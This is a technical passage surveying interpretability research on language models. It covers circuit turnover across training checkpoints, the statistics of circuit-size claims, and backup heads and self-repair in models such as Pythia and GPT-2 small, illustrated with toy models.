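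In Pythia-1.4B, circuits transferred better from rare words to common words than the reverse. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits had more edges and contained most of what the others used. This fits their agreement results, where rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

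The clearest evidence of a shared computation comes from an experiment that bypasses the circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction with the one from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the models above 70 million parameters then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. Swaps between prompts in the same band gave almost the same result.

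The result was similar for another 75 circuits from the agreement task. Edges specific to one band were 94% to 99% as useful on other bands as on their own. In Pythia-410M, circuits from different bands overlapped more (0.69) than circuits from the same band (0.63).

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

The last two columns of the table give two scores for the same core. Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head 4.6 to head 8.2 and no other edge from 4.6. Edge-level evaluation keeps the normal activation on that edge and corrupts everything else that 4.6 sends. Source-level evaluation keeps 4.6's normal output to every later component, because 4.6 is the source of at least one selected edge.

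In Pythia-1.4B, the core scores 12% at the edge level and 97% at the source level. Its source-level score is higher than the full circuit's edge-level score, although the core lacks most of that circuit's edges. A high source-level score therefore shows that a set of components is enough when each can send its output anywhere, but not that the selected connections are the ones the model needs.

Studies of training can reasonably use head-level comparisons to identify which heads hold a role, because these comparisons ignore much of the instability in individual edges. But two checkpoints could have the same list of heads and the same high source-level scores while information takes a different route between those heads.

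### The positive control and the limits of the study

A method that never finds functional differences would also have produced these results. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it has memorized. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads impaired only copying, and removing MLP layers impaired only the memorized answers, so these models used different components for the two rules.

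The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789. Circuits for different rules averaged 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Adding one rule's edges to the core did not help with the other rule.

That is a much starker contrast than one name mover replacing another. A transfer test also checks whether two circuits can do the same job, which they should be able to do even when one head has taken over another's role. Successful transfer between checkpoints would therefore support a stable algorithm, but it wouldn't show whether the model had come to rely on different heads.

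Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They studied one model family, two tasks and one kind of variation in the input, with only three extractions per condition. ACDC makes a single decision about each edge for all token positions, so it would miss cases where two bands use the same edge at different positions. Their main test can reliably detect a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage is at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. With it, they found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points. These disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros, but the larger models could hardly do the task under that intervention. The researchers don't claim that every structural difference is an artifact, and they leave Pythia's earlier checkpoints for future work.

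### Heads that matter on only one measure

*Ghost Heads Across Training* (2026) follows OLMo-3-7B from pre-training through a middle phase to reinforcement learning. The study patches the model on arithmetic and math problems and measures the effect in two ways. Greedy patching checks whether the model's top answer recovers, while distributional patching measures the probabilities of its possible answers.

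The two measures agree on most components but disagree about certain attention heads, which the study calls ghost heads. Patching a ghost head does a lot to restore the top answer but barely changes the distribution. This could happen when two answers are nearly tied, since a very small shift in probability can then change which one comes first.

Ghost heads are most prominent after a change in the training objective and fade as each phase goes on. During the middle phase, the patching effects become concentrated in a few heads on which both measures agree, and the ghost heads do not return during reinforcement learning. The pattern appears in three model families. A study that used only the greedy measure could therefore report that many new heads appeared at the start of a training phase and later disappeared, even though those heads barely affected the model's probabilities at any point.

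### How many interventions a claim about a circuit needs

Measuring a head's effect on a finite set of prompts adds another source of error. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out how many interventions a researcher needs before claiming that a circuit has a certain size.

On the name-completion task, they patch a set of heads by replacing the heads' outputs with those from a second prompt that has a different answer. The intervention succeeds if the model switches to the second prompt's answer. The circuit size is the smallest number of patched heads that gives a success rate above a threshold $\tau$, such as 90%.

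Say that the best set of heads succeeds with probability $\mu$, which is above $\tau$. If the researcher accepts an error rate of $\alpha$, the expected number of interventions is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D}, \qquad D = \mu\ln\frac{\mu}{\tau} + (1-\mu)\ln\frac{1-\mu}{1-\tau}.$$

$D$ measures the average evidence from one trial about whether the success rate is above the threshold. Near the threshold, $D$ shrinks with the square of the gap, so halving the gap means the test needs about four times as many interventions. With $\tau = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a set that succeeds 92% of the time needs at least 1,260 interventions, and one that succeeds 91% of the time needs at least 5,230. He and colleagues' tests used 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

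Testing circuits on small batches of prompts makes false claims more likely. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a researcher tried many sets of heads on the same prompts and reported a circuit if any set passed. When the best set's true performance was half a percentage point below the threshold, the researcher still reported success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Tigges and colleagues searched for name-completion circuits with 70 prompts and a performance threshold of 80%. They used a different procedure, but they also chose a circuit and judged it against a sharp threshold.

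A threshold can also make a circuit seem to change during training. In one GPT-2-style model, the circuit size at $\tau = 0.95$ went from two heads to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed steady. This would happen if the best pair of heads slipped from just above 95% to just below it and then recovered.

To certify that circuit size differs between two checkpoints, a researcher has to show that some pair of heads is enough at one and that no pair is enough at the other. In seven models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues needed between 32 and 45,000 interventions to certify that some small set of heads was enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to rule out every pair. These figures concern how many heads a circuit needs, not which ones. Testing one named head at two checkpoints should take far fewer interventions, because it doesn't involve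 ruling out every alternative.

### A control for claims of turnover

These results suggest a control that any claim of turnover should pass. Suppose a researcher extracts several circuits at checkpoint A and several at checkpoint B, using new prompts each time. Circuits from the same checkpoint differ only because of the prompts and the method, so their overlap shows how well the method agrees with itself. The average overlap between checkpoints should be lower than the average within either one:

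$$\bar J_{AB} < \min(\bar J_{AA}, \bar J_{BB}).$$

Both within-checkpoint averages are necessary because the method may be noisier at one stage of training than at another. The repeated runs also need new prompts. EAP-IG gives almost the same result each time it runs on the same prompts, so reusing them would put the within-checkpoint overlap close to 1 and make any difference between checkpoints look like a change in the model.

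With only a few extractions, the inequality can easily hold by chance. Three circuits from each of two checkpoints can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. Even if grouping them by checkpoint separates them better than any other split, there is a one in ten chance of that happening by luck. Four circuits per checkpoint give 35 possible splits and bring the chance below 3%. Extracting that many is practical for two checkpoints but not for 154, at least with ACDC, which takes about 14 hours to extract one circuit from Pythia-1.4B.

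Circuit size also needs checking. If the circuit at A has 100 edges and the one at B consists of 50 of those edges, their overlap is 0.5 even though no edge has replaced another.

Lower overlap alone is not enough, because the frequency bands satisfied the inequality in all five models on the copying task even though their circuits did the same work. The second part of the control is therefore direct ablation. Removing a head that supposedly left the circuit should hurt the model at A but not at B, and the reverse should hold for the head that replaced it. Each effect should be larger than that of removing random heads from the same layers, measured on prompts not used to choose the head.

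### Which evidence passes

Tigges and colleagues' overlap curves have no repeated extractions to compare with, so they can't show how much of the change comes from the discovery method. The figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues can't substitute for those extractions because they concern edges, and two circuits can share nearly all their heads but few of their edges. The gradual rise in overlap with the final circuit is harder to attribute to noise, which would produce a rise only if extraction became more consistent during training. But a dip at a single checkpoint, or a moderate level of overlap, is not evidence of turnover. The same caution applies to the answer-specific heads that Hakimi and colleagues tracked in OLMo-7B, because their labels depend on a threshold and were not checked with repeated measurements.

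Attention screens do better on the first part of the control. A screen scores each head separately, so its result doesn't depend on a choice between interchangeable edges. The largest falls that Xu recorded were also far greater than the noise in the scores, so they are real changes in where a head attends. But a move from slightly above the cutoff of 50 to slightly below it could be noise. Screens alone can't meet the second part, because a model may not depend on a head with the right attention pattern, as Xu showed for name movers in Pythia 1B.

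Ablations of named heads provide the best evidence that the model itself changed, though not all of them are convincing. The strongest case is subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B, where the scores of head 15.7 fell over most of training while those of head 13.7 rose. These scores use the relative probabilities of the two verbs, so ghost heads are less of a concern. A formal test would also compare these heads with random ones, but sampling error is very unlikely to produce two such long and opposite trends.

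Xu's ablations of the three heads that left Pythia 1B's induction circuit include random controls and also mostly pass. These heads mattered early in training but not at the end. The finished model had little accuracy to lose, but removing its final circuit still eliminated almost all of it, so the test could have detected a remaining contribution from the three heads. The main weakness is that Xu counted correct top answers, the kind of measure that ghost heads can distort. Repeating the ablations and measuring the probability of the correct token would settle this.

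The changes among the bracket-matching heads can't be confidently attributed to the model, because the effects were small and erratic and zeroing the heads may have produced part of them. The copy score of head 4.6 in Pythia-160M fell sharply, so that head's behavior probably did change. But no one has removed the head before and after the fall to find out whether name completion ever depended on its copying.

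## Backup heads and self-repair when a head is removed

Ablating a named head is the best available test of whether a model depends on it, but the result can be misleading. After the ablation, later parts of the model may contribute more to the answer, or work against it less, so the output changes little even though the head was important. Researchers call this self-repair. It happens within a single run of a model with fixed weights, so it is different from turnover, but it affects what an ablation can show at any checkpoint.

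### Removing GPT-2 small's name movers

Name mover heads perform the last step of GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, copying "Mary" into the prediction. Most kinds of head in the circuit have several members, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers by ablating the three they had found all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then ablated the name movers and path-patched every head's direct route to the logits again. Other heads now had a direct effect on the answer, and they called the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these eight closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subject of the clause, which is also "John".

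A circuit can pass a faithfulness test without including backup heads. Wang and colleagues built a smaller circuit without backup or negative name movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Its weakness showed up in the completeness test, where the full model kept much more of its performance than the smaller circuit did when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads.

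Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one part.

### Direct and total effects

Self-repair does not require dropout, although dropout could still have contributed to it in GPT-2. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. For each prompt, they tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

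They compared two measures of a layer's importance. Let $Y(u)$ be that logit on prompt $u$, and let $z'$ be the substitute for the output of layer $Z$. The total effect of the ablation is

$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(u \mid Z = z') - Y(u),$$

where everything after $Z$ recomputes. The direct effect is

$$\mathrm{DE} = Y(u \mid Z = z',\ M = m(u)) - Y(u),$$

where $M$ stands for all the other components and $m(u)$ for their normal outputs. Because nothing else can change, the direct effect includes only what the layer itself adds to the final residual stream.

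The total effect should usually be the more damaging of the two, since an ablation also deprives later layers of input they need. For most layers and prompts, McGrath and colleagues found the opposite. Suppose a layer adds 2.0 to the logit of "baseball", so that the direct effect of ablating it is −2.0. If the logit actually falls by only 0.6, changes in later layers must have restored the rest:

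$$\mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{DE} = -0.6 - (-2.0) = 1.4.$$

In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, attention in layer 20 compensated by contributing much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers also compensated. In the intact model they often lower the logit of the leading token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after an ablation they lowered it less. Changes in attention accounted for more of the compensation when the ablated layer was early. When it was layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the compensation came from MLP layers.

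A toy model shows how these two responses differ. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ equals $u$ in the intact model and an ablation sets $x$ to zero. The function $f$ stands for everything downstream:

$$f = -x \ \ \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \ \ \text{(self-repair)}.$$

Ablating $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. The downstream part keeps $y$ at zero in erasure by canceling whatever $x$ contributes, and keeps $y$ at $u$ in self-repair by supplying $u$ whenever $x$ does not. Later researchers call both kinds of recovery "self-repair", and the term has that broader meaning in the rest of this section.

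### LayerNorm rescaling and erasing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested single heads instead of layers, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In several model families, including Pythia, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they normally contributed most.

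Even heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B showed it, although no other head or MLP layer reads their output. The only remaining step that could respond is LayerNorm. Before the model computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A useful head often writes in a direction similar to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller factor, $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains:

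$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 15 and removing it makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. LayerNorm offsets more than half of the expected 0.5 drop, even though no other component changed its output.

These results depend on the ablation method. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 91% of tokens when Rushing and Nanda replaced the head's output with outputs from other text, 99% when they used an average, and 100% when they used zeros. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been helping to predict that token.

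Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they call this figure a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, so cases where LayerNorm made the loss worse counted as zero. They present the estimate only as a rough indication. LayerNorm has a smaller effect on studies that use a logit difference, because it scales both logits together. Scaling by 1.02 adds only about 0.07 to GPT-2 small's logit difference of 3.56.

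The erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole MLP layers came largely from a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, these neurons had typically been lowering the correct token's logit, and they lowered it less after the head was ablated. The neurons that did this varied with the text; for one head in that model, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but these changes largely canceled out.

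The amount of self-repair for the same head varied widely between tokens. There was almost none on some tokens, while on others the model predicted the correct token better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

Rushing and Nanda also questioned whether GPT-2 small's backup heads are a separate kind of head. On general text, those heads sometimes copy names even when no head is missing. They also copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One possible explanation is that many heads can perform the same task, and the first to do so adds a signal to the stream that stops later heads from repeating it. Removing the first head would also remove that signal. This explanation is part of what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a running guess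 at the next token. They note that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to fit the hypothesis, since self-repair appeared to be absent in those heads.

### Finding backups by removing heads twice

A backup that has no effect in the intact model looks just like an irrelevant head when a researcher ablates one head at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of main heads $\mathcal{S}$. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

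$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}}\right) - \mathcal{E}\!\left(z_{\emptyset} - z_{\{u\}}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the full set of logits, its subscript lists the removed heads, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the size of the change, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns high probability.

Gong and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name mover heads, ranked the other 141 heads, and compared the ranking with Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads. They report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

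| How the heads are ranked | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Effect of ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.76 |
| Growth from the first state to the second | 0.94 |

Because backups are rare, a ranking can have a high AUC and still place many other heads near the top. Four of the eight backups ranked in the top eight, and six ranked in the top twenty.

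The result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the AUC averaged only 0.40. LayerNorm can't explain the result either, because holding its scaling factors fixed raised the AUC to 0.98.

When Gong and colleagues zeroed the name movers, the logit difference fell by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. (Wang and colleagues found a 5% drop, but they used mean ablation and a wider range of sentence templates.) To check that the backups' increase supported the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, about half of the backups' increase of 1.11, so other components may have compensated for the frozen backups.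 Freezing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered the logit difference more, by 0.90, so the original list of backups probably leaves out some heads that take part in the repair.

The backups as a group were already contributing 0.57 before anyone removed the name movers, so they weren't fully dormant. Ranking heads in the intact model by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers identifies the backups with an AUC of 0.93, although ablating heads one at a time in that model fails to find them.

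The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests involving four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair does have a single explanation. In their account, the compensating parts already work against the signal in the intact model, and an ablation simply weakens the signal they respond to.

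Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers then set the core to different values and measured how later units responded.

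Let $a$ be a core neuron's activation on a statement, $a'$ its activation on the twin, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}.$$

A dose of 1 is the normal activation, −1 is the twin's, and 0 is the midpoint, where the neuron no longer indicates whether the statement is true. If the normal activation is 3 and the twin's is −1, the midpoint is 1, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of 2(1 − 0)/(−1 − 3), or −0.5. Zeroing this neuron therefore reverses its signal at half strength rather than just removing it. If the twin's activation were 1 instead, zeroing would give a dose of −2, which is outside the range between the two normal activations.

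To measure a later unit's contribution, Ahmad and colleagues give the unit its value from the twin, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and record how much the margin in favor of the right verdict falls. A negative contribution means that the unit works against the right verdict. Their claim is that, for doses between −1 and 1, the contribution is roughly a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

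They call a unit with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay.

For example, a neuron in layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B has an own value of −1.78 on true statements and a $\gamma$ of −1.16.

| Dose to the core | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −2.94 | −2.86 |
| 0 (no signal) | −1.78 | |
| −0.5 (the zeroing example) | −1.20 | |
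| −1 (fully reversed) | −0.62 | −0.50 |

An ablation that put the core at −0.5 would raise this neuron's predicted contribution by 1.74. That contribution would still count against the right verdict, only less strongly than before, but the increase would look like self-repair.

Of the 81 later units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. They had chosen units that raise or lower the logits of words such as "true" and "fake", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for the model as a whole. They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The response was smooth but not exactly straight, and curves through the same three points predicted the new measurements better. Beyond full reversal,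 the response leveled off. LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

The weights also partly explain the slopes. Units tended to have steeper slopes when the directions they read more closely matched the direction in which the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

Ahmad and colleagues then varied the dose to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. Ten heads in the circuit come late enough to read the output of those two, and seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. The seven were head 10.7, a negative name mover; head 10.0, the third name mover; and five backup heads. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next, and the backup heads' slopes ranged from −0.02 to −0.13.

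The other three heads did not fit. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded, and the second negative name mover, 11.10, responded along a curve. Its response became linear when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled 10.7, so 11.10 had probably been reacting to 10.7. The count of seven depends on the method, since all ten heads passed under the procedure used for the true-or-false task.

By these figures, head 10.7 provides most of the compensation for a missing name-mover signal. At a dose of 0, its contribution rises by 0.89, while the contributions of the five backup heads rise by a total of 0.31, assuming their effects are additive.

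### Correction between layers in the intact model

Parts of a model also oppose each other when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text. They compared layers using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the contributions of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Random vectors with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity of almost exactly zero. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

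To test whether the next layer was responding to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew almost in proportion to the scaling. When they removed the contribution, some next layers, mostly early ones, added a vector in the same direction as the missing one. A layer can therefore go from opposing a signal to partly supplying it. Many of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights changed similarly, from opposing the right verdict to supporting it at a large enough dose.

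However, this correction doesn't explain backup heads in general, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families that lack it. It also concerns a layer's whole contribution, most of which may be unrelated to any particular answer.

### A spare or a counterweight

A backup head contributes little until the main head is removed. Some other heads oppose the answer all along, and oppose it less when the main head's signal weakens. With redundancy, by contrast, several heads already do the same job, and when one is removed the others continue as before.

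In the invented cases below, a main head adds 2.0 to the logit difference and one other component also matters.

| Arrangement | Other component, main head present | Other component, main head removed | Change from removing the main head | Change from removing only the other component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | +2.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Spare | 0 | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Counterweight | −1.4 | 0 | −0.6 | +1.4 |

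With redundancy, removing the main head lowers the logit difference from 4.0 to 2.0, a drop equal to the head's full contribution. There has been no self-repair, even though accuracy would not change because the model still gives the right answer. Removing only the other component from the intact model can distinguish a spare from a counterweight, but removing the main head can't, because the logit difference falls by 0.6 in both cases.

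Ahmad and colleagues rely instead on the shape of the response. A component that switches on when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump, but the component they measured changed steadily with the dose. This counts against the switch in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, but a spare can also respond gradually. Suppose the downstream function were $f = u - x$, where $u$ is the value of $x$ in the intact model. This spare would contribute nothing in the intact model, half of $u$ if $x$ lost half its strength, and all of $u$ if $x$ disappeared. Its response is a straight line with the same slope as erasure, $f = -x$. The two differ only in the value of $f$ itself, so in the intact model the spare contributes nothing and erasure contributes $-u$.

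By that test, the true-or-false neurons that Ahmad and colleagues feature are real counterweights, because they oppose the right verdict before any intervention. So is head 10.7, which normally works against the correct name. But Gong and colleagues found that the backup heads, as a group, help the answer in the intact model and help more once the name movers are removed. It is therefore misleading to call the group counterweights because their slopes are negative.

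The two studies can't answer the question for each head because their tests hardly overlap. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, while Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 in place, so its output could change. Conditional co-ablation is also designed to find components whose effect grows, so a counterweight, whose effect shrinks from 1.4 to 0 in the table, would rank near the bottom. The dose experiments can detect both kinds of change but covered only heads from the published circuit. Varying the dose to all three name movers and reporting each backup head's contribution at every dose, including in the intact model, would show which heads are spares.

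### Ablations at different checkpoints

Self-repair could distort comparisons between checkpoints if its strength changes during training. In the open model OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent sign of the correction between adjacent layers at the 5% point in training, but it had appeared by 21% and kept getting stronger.

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 at both an early and a late checkpoint, but later components make up for 0.4 of its loss at the early checkpoint and 1.4 at the late one. Ablating the head would then reduce the output by 1.6 early and 0.6 late. The head would seem to have lost most of its role, although only the components around it had changed. Measuring its direct effect at both checkpoints would reveal the mistake. The output ratio that Tigges and colleagues computed for Pythia partly avoids this problem because path patching keeps other heads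 from responding, but MLP neurons that erase part of a head's output could still hide some of its effect.

Growing self-repair is very unlikely to explain the best example of turnover, head 15.7 in Pythia 1B. This head carried the subject's number early in training, before its score fell from 49% to 4%. Because it is in the last layer, only LayerNorm could compensate for its removal.

Self-repair is a greater concern for Xu's result on induction in the same model. Removing the three heads that had left the circuit did not hurt the finished model's performance, but at least one of them, 5.7, has ten layers after it that could have compensated. This would be less of a concern if induction heads lack self-repair, as was Rushing and Nanda's impression. Gong and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, because in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, their method found heads that helped compensate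 for missing induction heads better than random ones did. A direct test would remove Pythia's final induction heads first and then the three that left the circuit. It would have to track the correct token's logit rather than accuracy, since without the final circuit the model gets almost no sequences right.

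## Why a role can move between heads while the output stays the same

Self-repair lasts only while a head is missing, because it doesn't change any weights. In turnover, other heads take over a role across thousands of weight updates, without anyone removing a head. A model could in principle show either one without the other.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair helps to keep performance steady while heads change, but they did not test this. Their list of future work nevertheless describes self-repair and load-balancing as mechanisms "which ensure consistent task performance despite component fluctuations".

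### How self-repair could lead to turnover

If a weight update slightly weakens a name mover head, later heads respond to the weaker signal by contributing more on the next run, so the output hardly changes. Because the loss also hardly changes, training does little to restore the name mover, which can keep weakening.

The effect could be large. Suppose later layers made up for 70% of a small drop in a head's contribution, as they did for full ablations in the middle of McGrath and colleagues' model. Weakening the head would then lower the output by only 30% as much as it would without repair. Near its minimum, the training loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so it would rise by only 9% as much. The loss would constrain the head about eleven times less tightly, though it would still pull the head back. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair of single heads in the finished Pythia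 1B was incomplete.

In most of the known cases, however, the order of layers rules out the simplest self-repair explanation, that the new leading head was compensating for the old one. A head can respond only to heads in earlier layers. The leading agreement head changed in seven of the training runs that Yao and colleagues studied (Pythia 1B and six of the ten Pythia-410M runs). In five of the seven, the new leader was in the same layer as the old one or an earlier layer, so it could not have compensated for the old leader within a forward pass. In four of those five, the old leader was in the last layer, where only the final LayerNorm could compensate for it. Self-repair may still contribute to turnover elsewhere, but it contributed little in these models.

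Self-repair can also change as a model learns. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports an initial experiment on head 9.9, a name mover in GPT-2 small. During fine-tuning on name-completion prompts, self-repair for this head grew steadily until it shifted abruptly. The experiment did not measure whether another head took over the role, so it does not test Tigges and colleagues' suggestion.

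### What the loss leaves free

More generally, two heads that add to the same output can exchange work because the loss depends only on the sum of their contributions.

Ji and colleagues give an example with two parameters. Let $u$ and $v$ be small changes to the weights of a trained model, and let

$$K(u,v) = (u+v)^2$$

measure how far its predictions move. Raising $u$ by 0.3 and lowering $v$ by 0.3 costs nothing, while raising both by 0.3 costs 0.36. The good settings form a valley with a flat floor along the line $u = -v$.

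The local learning coefficient, written $\lambda$, describes how much room such a valley leaves. The volume of settings where $K$ is below a small number $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ gets smaller. In the example, these settings form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss were $u^2 + v^2$ instead, they would form a disk with an area of $\pi\epsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. A direction in which the loss rises as a square adds 1/2 to the coefficient, one in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a flat direction adds nothing. The coefficient therefore counts constrained directions, with less weight on those where the loss rises slowly at first. It does not show where on the valley floor a model is, or whether training will move it.

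*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of the local learning coefficient for single heads, which holds all other weights fixed. In a two-layer model, the heads' coefficients were similar early in training and later diverged by type of head. The method assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training, and nobody knows the true values for a transformer. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues trust the ranking of heads more than the numbers.

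A coefficient for one head also can't show that work could shift between two heads. With $v$ fixed at zero, the example becomes $K = u^2$, so $u$ looks fully constrained, and the same is true of $v$ when $u$ is fixed. The two separate coefficients add up to 1, but the joint coefficient is 1/2, and the flat direction shows up only in this difference.

Ji and colleagues compared the joint and separate estimates for the eight heads in the first layer of Pythia 1B. At the end of training, the joint estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate ones. This small gap is only weak evidence that the heads have little freedom to trade off against each other, because the estimate apparently came from a setting where it mostly adds up how steep the loss is. Measured this way, the joint steepness equals the sum of the separate ones even for $(u+v)^2$, where $u$ and $v$ can fully offset each other.

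Ablations of the same eight heads show the division of work changing. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, the effect of removing all eight together hardly changed, but the sum of the drops from removing each head alone grew from 0.08 to 0.70. Part of this change may be due to removing heads by zeroing their outputs.

### A toy model with two heads

The following model is only an illustration, with convenient numbers. Heads $a$ and $b$ contribute amounts $a$ and $b$ to an output that should equal 1, and training reduces

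$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-1)^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}(a^2+b^2).$$

The last term is weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights toward zero. If each weight moves continuously down the slope of the loss, then

$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = 2-(2+k)(a+b), \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = -k(a-b).$$

With $k = 0.1$, an error in the total decays 21 times as fast as a difference between the heads. The output would therefore look steady while each head's contribution to it slowly changed.

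If $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ at the start, then by time 10 head $b$'s share has risen from 10% to about 35%, while the total has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.95. Eventually the heads contribute equally. This is rebalancing, because both heads keep the role.

Without weight decay, $k$ is zero and the difference never changes. Random noise in the target value would not change the difference either, because the noise pushes both heads by the same amount. The heads can therefore drift along a flat direction only if something else causes the drift.

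Suppose head $a$ is now needed for another job. We can represent this simply by adding a penalty of $c\,a^2/2$ to the loss. With $k = 0.01$ and $c = 0.5$, $a$ settles near 0.02 and $b$ near 0.97, so head $b$ has replaced head $a$ and the total is 0.99.

The output does dip during the exchange, though. If the penalty appears all at once, the total drops to about 0.84 before recovering. With a penalty one tenth as large, it drops only to about 0.97, but the exchange takes more than six times as long and head $a$ keeps a contribution of 0.14. A model can therefore replace a head with little visible change in output if the competing pressure is weak or builds up slowly.

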